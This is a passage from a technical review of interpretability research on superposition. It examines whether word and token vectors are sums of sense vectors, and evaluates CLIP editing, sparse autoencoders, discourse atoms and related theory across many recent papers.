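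They tested this on Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an encoding of the prompt. The encoding comes from CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images, and contains a vector for each token.

The first experiment asked whether the generator can draw a sum at all. White and Cotterell encoded two prompts separately, such as "dog" and "lake", and gave the generator

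0.5 × CLIP("dog") + 0.5 × CLIP("lake")

They generated 30 images for each of nine pairs. Both objects appeared in 41.5 percent of the images, only the first in 35.2 percent, only the second in 20 percent, and neither in 3.3 percent. The results ranged from 5 of 30 images for "bear" and "hat" to 22 for "cat" and "tree". None of the images generated from one prompt alone contained both objects.

However, White and Cotterell had already seen the effect in these nine pairs, so 41.5 percent is not an estimate of how often a sum works. They also discarded some pairs whose objects often appear together anyway. Eight of the nine pairs combine an animal with a setting or something it could wear, and the ninth is "snow" and "church", so both parts fit easily into one picture. "Cat" plus "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and "a completely black cat" plus "a completely white cat" produced a cat that was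 both black and white. White and Cotterell suggested that similar concepts interfere because they share directions. The experiment shows that the generator can sometimes draw both parts of a sum, but it does not show that CLIP represents an ambiguous word as a sum.

### Changing which bat appears

In their second experiment, White and Cotterell wrote five to eight sets of three sentences for each of six ambiguous words, such as "a bat in a box", "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store". They took the vector for "bat" from each sentence and found the main directions in which the clear uses differ from the ambiguous one. From these directions they computed a vector for each sense, v1 and v2, and made each roughly perpendicular to the examples of the other sense.

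To push a prompt towards the second sense, they removed the component of the word's vector in the plane of v1 and v2. Then they added the part of v2 perpendicular to v1, scaled to the full length of v2. They tried this on 14 prompts, with 30 images for each version. The table gives the total counts for each word, and its last two columns count only images that show the intended sense alone.

| Word (first sense, second sense) | Images per version | Unedited: first only, second only, both | Edited towards first | Edited towards second |
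|---|---|---|---|---|
| bass (instrument, fish) | 90 | 49, 38, 1 | 83 | 82 |
| bat (animal, sports) | 120 | 86, 21, 6 | 105 | 85 |
| crane (bird, machine) | 90 | 52, 29, 8 | 80 | 75 |
| glasses (drinking, reading) | 30 | 8, 21, 1 | 24 | 29 |
| seal (wax, animal) | 60 | 2, 47, 8 | 47 | 60 |
| trunk (luggage, tree) | 30 | 15, 13, 2 | 30 | 28 |

Editing changes which sense the generator draws. For example, the prompt "a bat" produced 30 images of the animal. After an edit towards the sports sense, 16 images showed only a sports bat, 8 showed both and 2 showed only the animal. But editing did little to stop the generator from drawing both senses, which happened in 6 percent of the unedited images and 4 percent of the edited ones.

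White and Cotterell's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that CLIP's vectors incorporate a sum of the possible meanings, because the procedure adds the wanted sense as well as removing the other. Suppose v1 is (1, 0) and v2 is (0.6, 0.8). After an edit towards the second sense, the part of the word's vector in the plane of v1 and v2 is (0, 1), whatever it was before. The edit would therefore work equally well if the original vector had contained neither sense. They also argued that the vector can be written as a part in the plane plus a remainder, but that is true of any vector and any plane.

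One of their observations is evidence against a sum with positive weights. The vectors from ambiguous sentences usually had negative dot products with both v1 and v2. Under the Linearity Assertion, a vector that was half of each sense should have positive dot products with both, since each sense vector has a positive dot product with its own direction and one near zero with the other. The sense directions are only rough estimates, so the observation doesn't refute the assertion.

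In the clear handwritten sentences, a word like "fruit" or "baseball" always comes just before "bat", so v2 may partly encode "baseball" rather than a sense of "bat". Six of the 14 test prompts, including "a bat" and "a bass", were also used to find the directions, although the editing worked on the other prompts too. White and Cotterell acknowledged that they used few sentences and edited only the ambiguous word's vector, when other tokens' vectors may also carry information about the sense.

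### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inside of language models now usually look for sparse directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that turns a vector x into a long list of feature weights f and then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the directions, which correspond to atoms. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i. The second term penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero. A sparse autoencoder computes all the weights in one step, and the number of active features can vary, while k-SVD searches for each vector's atoms one at a time and stops at a fixed number. The autoencoder's weights also can't be negative, and its dictionary is usually much larger, with 24,576 features for vectors of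 768 numbers in the example below.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether these features separate senses, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same sense, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half it has different senses, for example when one sentence is about astronauts. For each sentence they found the feature with the largest weight at the shared word. If this feature was the same in both sentences, they counted the word as having the same sense. Guessing would be right half the time.

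They trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small, mostly with sentences from the same dataset as the test. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 as the number of features increased from 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions, then stopped improving. They also tested three autoencoders released by others. The middle columns below are calculated from their published recall and specificity.

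| Model | Same strongest feature when senses match | Same strongest feature when senses differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

In Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature gives almost no information about a word's sense. In GPT-2 it gives some, but most pairs with different senses still share their strongest feature.

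The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "same" would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. At layer 4, the standard autoencoder scored 0.76. Variants that other researchers had designed to improve the trade-off between rebuilding vectors accurately and using few active features scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than that baseline. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that improving this trade-off doesn't necessarily produce features that separate meanings better.

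But the test may be too harsh. With the default settings, an average of 531 features were active at once, and the test used only the strongest. That feature may represent the word's spelling or grammar while a weaker one represents its sense, a limitation that Minegishi and colleagues acknowledged. For "left" in BERT, Yun and colleagues chose an atom that fitted the distinction they wanted to make, whereas this test has to use whichever feature is strongest. A classifier that used all the features would show whether they contain information about the word's sense that the test missed.

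Some individual features correspond to senses. To interpret a feature, Minegishi and colleagues looked at which output words its direction makes more likely. For "space" in the sentence about astronauts, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for "space" meaning the gap between teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated". The result for "ball" was worse, because the leading candidates for the dance sense were word fragments such as "oons", which would complete "balloons".

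They also found that a word's strongest feature was more likely to differ between senses from around layer 6 onwards, and in the output of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens. That is plausible, but as they pointed out, features that fired at random would score almost perfectly on this measure. The strongest attention features were also less likely to match when the senses matched, so some of their apparent advantage may come from inconsistency.

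Sparse autoencoders do better with broader categories. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how distinctly each feature responds to different classes of text, on a scale from 0 to 1. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.343 for the model's own neurons and 0.539 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Still, all four parts of speech shared about 18 percent of the most active features, compared with 38 percent of the neurons. This supports the use of sparse features in general, but distinguishing parts of speech doesn't separate the two main senses of "bank", which are both nouns.

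Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed theoretically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder is certain to recover the true features only when they are extremely sparse, so that two are hardly ever active together. In one of their examples, two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so the vector contains only their difference and the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. This suggests that word senses should be easy to recover when the sentence makes the meaning clear, because only one sense should be active. Recovery would be harder from the input vector of an ambiguous word if that vector contains several senses at once.

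### What is missing for input vectors

Recent work on word senses in language models mostly concerns occurrence vectors. For example, *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) clusters a model's output vectors for each token, with one cluster for each sense. This is the multi-prototype approach with a transformer in place of the averaged context. It can find senses that the model has distinguished, but it can't show whether the input vector contained them.

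*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) is the work closest to the old pseudoword tests. Regneri and colleagues merged up to 50 pairs of very dissimilar words, so that "structure" and "marmelade" became "structalade", and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories. The models' internal vectors distinguished the two meanings of the merged words. However, the standard GPT-2 tokenizer splits the merged words into several tokens, so "structalade" has no single input vector to compare with those of the original words.

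No published test appears to directly compare an ambiguous token's input vector in a large language model with a weighted sum of its sense vectors. A small-scale version would be fairly easy, since Regneri and colleagues trained each of their models in 25 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. One could choose pairs of words that are each a single token, give each pair's pseudoword its own token, and train one model on the merged text and another on the original. A linear map learned from the unmerged words would make the two sets of input vectors comparable, as in the word2vec experiment by Arora's group.

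Such a test could also measure the weights. Regneri and colleagues already chose words whose frequencies differ by up to a factor of 10. At a ratio of 10, Theorem 2 gives the rarer word a weight of 0.09 and the 2016 rule gives it about 0.5, so even a rough measurement could distinguish the two predictions.

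## What the result showed about superposition in neural networks

Arora and colleagues wrote that word senses lie "in linear superposition", meaning that a word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses. Since 2022, researchers who study the inside of neural networks have mostly used "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They also called the work on word senses the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they knew of, and credited Goh with extending the idea to other kinds of vectors.

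### Goh's thought vectors

Many neural networks consist of an encoder, which compresses an input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector into an output. In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) studied these vectors. Others had already noticed that some directions in the vector space have a meaning. For example, if you average the vectors of several smiling faces and add the result to the vector of another face, the decoder draws that face smiling. Goh conjectured that each vector is a sum of a few such directions, and cited the word-sense result as a precedent. He then ran k-SVD on the vectors of two trained networks.

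The first network compressed and redrew photographs of faces. When Goh rebuilt a face one atom at a time, the decoder first drew a generic face, then added the details that made it recognisable. Individual atoms changed the angle of the head, the lighting, the expression or the facial hair.

The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for photographs. One photograph's vector broke down into atoms for a keyboard and for skateboarders. The skateboarders apparently came from some Lego figures in the photograph, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. When Goh mixed the vectors of two unrelated sentences, one sentence usually dominated the output.

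Unlike the word-sense papers, these experiments let Goh see how the network itself responds to an atom, because the decoder is part of the network. But he showed selected examples, without counting successes or trying random directions for comparison. He also left open whether the sparse structure comes from the data or from the design of the network, and whether sparse coding is the true model or only an approximation.

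The signs of the weights seem to depend on the network's design. In the captioning network, nearly all the important weights were positive, which Goh attributed to a step that makes every number in the vector positive. In the face network, the atoms had weights of both signs. Goh's explanation doesn't account for the mostly positive weights in word vectors, because those vectors contain negative numbers.

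*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) soon applied the method to sentences. It followed both Goh and Arora's group, and fitted 2,000 atoms to sentence vectors of 500 numbers each.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as being about football, that the network represents as a direction. The network's vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In 300 dimensions, at most 300 directions can be at right angles to each other. Any further features must overlap with others, so measuring one also picks up part of the others, an error called interference. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, because few are present at the same time.

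Suppose a single number h stores two features as h = f1 − f2. The network reads the first back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0, the network reads both correctly. If both are 0.8, h is 0 and the network reads both as 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the errors become negligible as the features get sparser. Without the ReLU, at least half of each feature's variation stays unexplained, however sparse the features are.

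Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, it kept only the top five, however sparse the features were.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a similar result for networks that replace the ReLU with a power function, t^m with m odd. Let d be the number of dimensions and p the chance that a feature is present. With a linear decoder, overlapping directions can reduce the error only by an amount proportional to pd, which is no better than giving d features a dimension each. With the power function and very sparse features, the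 reduction can be proportional to pd^m. For ten dimensions and m = 3, that is 1,000p instead of 10p, ignoring constant factors.

### A sum of senses needs no compression

The Linearity Assertion doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. In Theorem 2, the sum comes from averaging over the contexts of each sense, which works in any number of dimensions. Schütze's count vectors are also sums of sense vectors, even if every possible neighbouring word has its own dimension and nothing is compressed.

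If a language had only two topics, clothing and football, and its word vectors had three dimensions, the vector for "tie" could be (0.9, 0.1, 0). This is a weighted sum of two sense vectors at right angles, which don't interfere with each other and leave one dimension unused, so it is superposition in the 2016 sense but not the 2022 sense.

Word vectors could represent more topics than they have dimensions even if none of them were a sum of sense vectors. For example, if every word had a single meaning and belonged to one of 2,000 topics, vectors of 300 numbers could still represent all the topics.

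The pseudoword tests therefore support only the claim about sums, because the theory would predict the same results for vectors of 3,000 numbers.

Recent papers still define superposition differently. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines it as the representations of several concepts adding up, without requiring more concepts than dimensions. This is close to the 2016 usage. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature accurately. Shi and colleagues use much the same definition but specify the kind of decoder allowed.

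### Are there really 2,000 features?

The discourse atoms come much closer to the newer meaning of superposition. There are nearly seven atoms per dimension, and each word uses at most five. But k-SVD returns however many atoms the researcher asks for, so the number isn't itself a discovery. Arora and colleagues settled on about 2,000 because most atoms recurred when they reran the program, and they could tell what most of the atoms were about.

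Directions can recur without being parts of a sum. A clustering program run repeatedly on the home addresses of everyone on Earth would find thousands of the same cities each time, but that wouldn't show that a map represents thousands of features in two dimensions, because an address isn't a sum of several cities. Stable atoms might likewise just be tight groups of words. To show superposition, you would have to show that word vectors are sums of several atoms, and that such sums fit them better than they fit vectors without this structure.

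Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and on random vectors with the same mean and variance, then compared how well a sparse sum could rebuild each set. They did the same with artificial data built from known sparse features. The gap between GloVe vectors and random vectors was smaller than the gap between the artificial data and its random counterpart.

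This suggests that the sparse structure in word vectors is fairly weak. Some of the remaining gap may not be due to sparse features, because the random vectors apparently didn't have the same correlations between dimensions as the word vectors. Mu and Viswanath found that word vectors have a few dominant directions, which an autoencoder can exploit even if the vectors aren't sums of atoms. Heap and colleagues also used only one random seed for this test.

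There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. GloVe and word2vec both fit co-occurrence statistics with plain dot products, much like the small network without a ReLU, which never stored more features than it had dimensions.

However, the features in that network were independent, unlike topics in real text. If two features always have the same value f, one dimension can store both without a ReLU. With a weight of 1/√2 for each feature, the stored value is h = f/√2 + f/√2 = √2 f, and multiplying h by 1/√2 gives f, the correct value for both. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. Overlap between related features helps to recover them, but would cause errors if they were unrelated.

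They tested the idea on Wikipedia text by training networks to record which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. In a network with only 200 dimensions, the directions for related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports terms. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The discourse atoms for related topics also lie close together.

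Word vectors may well be in superposition in this broader sense. But this is a weaker claim than saying that the vectors hold 2,000 independent features, because related topics need fewer dimensions.

The best evidence for the stronger claim is that words share atoms and each word needs only about five. Averaging explains why "tie" is a sum, but its parts could have been useless for describing other words. Any 300 axes at right angles could also describe every word, but a word would normally need far more than five of them for an equally good fit.

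Interference also seems to limit how many atoms sparse coding can recover, as you would expect if the atoms share dimensions. According to *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, the squares of a word's weights add up to at most roughly the squared length of its vector, so using more atoms means smaller weights. For a vector of length 1, five equal weights would be 0.45 each, and 25 would be 0.2 each. Among 2,000 random directions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.2 with it, so 25 real atoms would be hard to distinguish from accidental matches.

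If each of the 2,000 atoms had its own dimension, much smaller weights would be readable. But the same limit on how small a readable weight can be applies to any 2,000 directions in this space, including meaningless ones. So the limit is a consequence of superposition if the atoms are real, but it is only weak evidence that they are real.

### Features of a word and features of a sentence

In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the weights in the sum depend on the current input, and an absent feature has a weight of zero. The vector for "tie", however, always contains all the word's senses, although a speaker normally means only one.

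You can remove this mismatch by treating the word, rather than the sentence, as the input. "Can refer to clothing" and "can refer to a drawn match" are both true of the word "tie", while most of the other 2,000 possible features are absent. That fits the newer definition, which Elhage and colleagues extended to word embeddings. But the features then describe how people use a word across the corpus, whereas interpretability researchers usually want to know what a network represents about the text it is processing.

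One remark by Arora and colleagues is closer to what those researchers are looking for. They wrote that the discourse vector at a typical place in a text seems to be a sum of about three or four atoms. These topics are present together, and their weights change from passage to passage. But they mentioned this only briefly and left its implications for future work. GloVe and skip-gram also never compute a vector for a passage, although CBOW does something similar by averaging the vectors of the surrounding words.

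No embedding model extracts the atoms. Researchers find them afterwards with a separate algorithm. Skip-gram computes a score for each of tens of thousands of possible neighbours from a word's 300-number vector, but it never measures how much of each atom the vector contains. The atoms may still be real structure in the vectors, but this leaves open whether a network would use the same units.

The word-sense papers didn't show a network computing with atoms. Elhage and colleagues showed computation in superposition in small networks that calculated absolute values. Shi and colleagues treat storage and computation as separate questions, because for some families of yes-or-no tasks a network needs more width to compute all the answers than to store them.

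Shi and colleagues also grade claims about features, from the weakest, that a feature is present in a vector, to the strongest, that it explains the network's computation. Claims near the top of this scale require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. The atoms for "tie" belong near the bottom. Goh's experiments belong somewhat higher because he changed the vectors and looked at the new outputs, though he didn't measure the effects systematically.

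### Readable features from random networks

Much of the confidence in discourse atoms comes from their lists of nearest words, which seem too coherent to be accidental. Researchers judge the features of large language models in a similar way, and Heap and colleagues examined how much this kind of evidence proves.

They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors inside the original and randomised models. For each feature in a sample, another language model processed passages that activated the feature and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

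The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A random network has learned nothing from text, but it still gives the same token much the same vector each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for that token. Such a feature is easy to explain. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. The results show only that a high average score doesn't prove that the features come from learning. Heap and colleagues did not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

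They also suggested that the sparse structure might come from the text. If a vector x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, and a layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same weights z and new directions WD. A random linear layer therefore preserves superposition already in its input. In another of their experiments, a small random network made unstructured input look sparser, so some of the structure may come from the network's design.

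The problem is slightly different for discourse atoms, because training places the vectors of similar words close together. Almost any direction near some words therefore has a readable list of neighbours. The vector for "trousers" would pass the test, since its neighbours are presumably other clothes. Readable lists are good evidence that the word vectors capture meaning, but weak evidence that k-SVD has split them in the right way.

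A better control would use 2,000 randomly chosen word vectors as the atoms and repeat the police lineup and the 2010 test. A sharp drop in the scores would be much stronger evidence than any list of words that the learned atoms are the true features. If the scores hardly changed, there would be little reason to think so.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran controls of this type on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They kept parts of the autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the restricted ones scored 0.87. On a test of whether editing a feature changes the model's answers as intended, the fully trained ones scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.73. So even a successful edit, like those in Goh's experiments, doesn't show that a direction is one of the network's own features.

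One of these baselines is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful learned direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models they used, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can fit data well without recovering most of the features behind it. They created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

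AI safety was part of the motivation for *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help rule out harmful behaviour. Missing the rare features is a serious problem for safety because a list without them can't do that.

Discourse atoms are probably an easier case, because there are fewer atoms per dimension and each word uses only five. Like k-SVD, the most successful autoencoder allowed a fixed number of features at a time, and it recovered 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common. But topics in real text are not equally common, so k-SVD could well have missed many of the rarer ones.

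### How recent papers use the result

Some recent papers cite the word-sense work mainly as history. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion of superposition to early work by Arora's group and Goh. That seems fair, since both proposed that vectors are sparse sums of more directions than there are dimensions and used dictionary learning to look for those directions.

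Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) write in *FaithfulSAE* that superposition in word embeddings has provided "substantial evidence" for superposition in neural networks. This is too strong if superposition means that networks save space by representing more features than they have dimensions. There is substantial evidence that word vectors are sums of sense vectors, but such sums don't require more features than dimensions, and the evidence for the number of atoms is much weaker. GloVe also isn't a neural network in the usual sense, since it fits vectors directly to a table of word co-occurrence counts.

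Discourse atoms compare well with the sparse autoencoder features that Cho and colleagues measured. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points, and counted how many features had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 71 percent did in one Pythia model, but only 9 to 11 percent did in Llama 3.1 8B. About two thirds of the discourse atoms had a match at the stricter threshold of 0.85. The comparison is rough, because Cho and colleagues allowed each feature only one partner.

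Networks also differ in how much superposition they have, so a result about word vectors can't settle the question for all of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many neurons a network would need to represent its features without interference, and divided this by the number it has. A ratio above 1 indicates superposition. Some networks they trained on algorithmic tasks stayed at or below 1, probably because the inputs weren't sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

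In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) cite "tie" as an example of superposition "in the wild". They assume that a vector is a sparse sum of known directions, then ask when a ReLU with suitable offsets can identify which features are present. They prove that, with n well-spread directions in d dimensions, this usually works for random combinations of up to roughly d / log n features. For this to work on every combination, the limit is roughly √d features if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, and √(d / log n) if they are random.

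With 300 dimensions and 2,000 atoms, these formulas give about 39, 17 and 6, ignoring constant factors. Five atoms per word is below all three, so the claim about discourse atoms is at least plausible in terms of capacity. But the theorems assume that every feature is either fully present or absent and that the directions are well spread, and some discourse atoms are probably too similar to meet the second assumption.

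The three atoms in a plane from the section on sparse coding show how a dot product can give a false reading. If clothing (1, 0) and football (0, 1) are both present, the vector is (1, 1). Its dot product is 1 with each of them and 1.4 with the sportswear atom (0.6, 0.8), even though sportswear is absent. When sportswear is the only feature present, its dot product is only 1, so an offset large enough to suppress the false reading would also suppress the true one.

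"Tie" is a reasonable motivating example, since its vector does look like a sparse sum of atoms, and the theorems don't depend on the example. It is less convincing as evidence that there are more features than dimensions, because Arora and colleagues had to choose the number of features, which the theory takes as given. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a criterion that can be computed for a particular set of directions, so one could check how many discourse atoms a ReLU could reliably identify at once.
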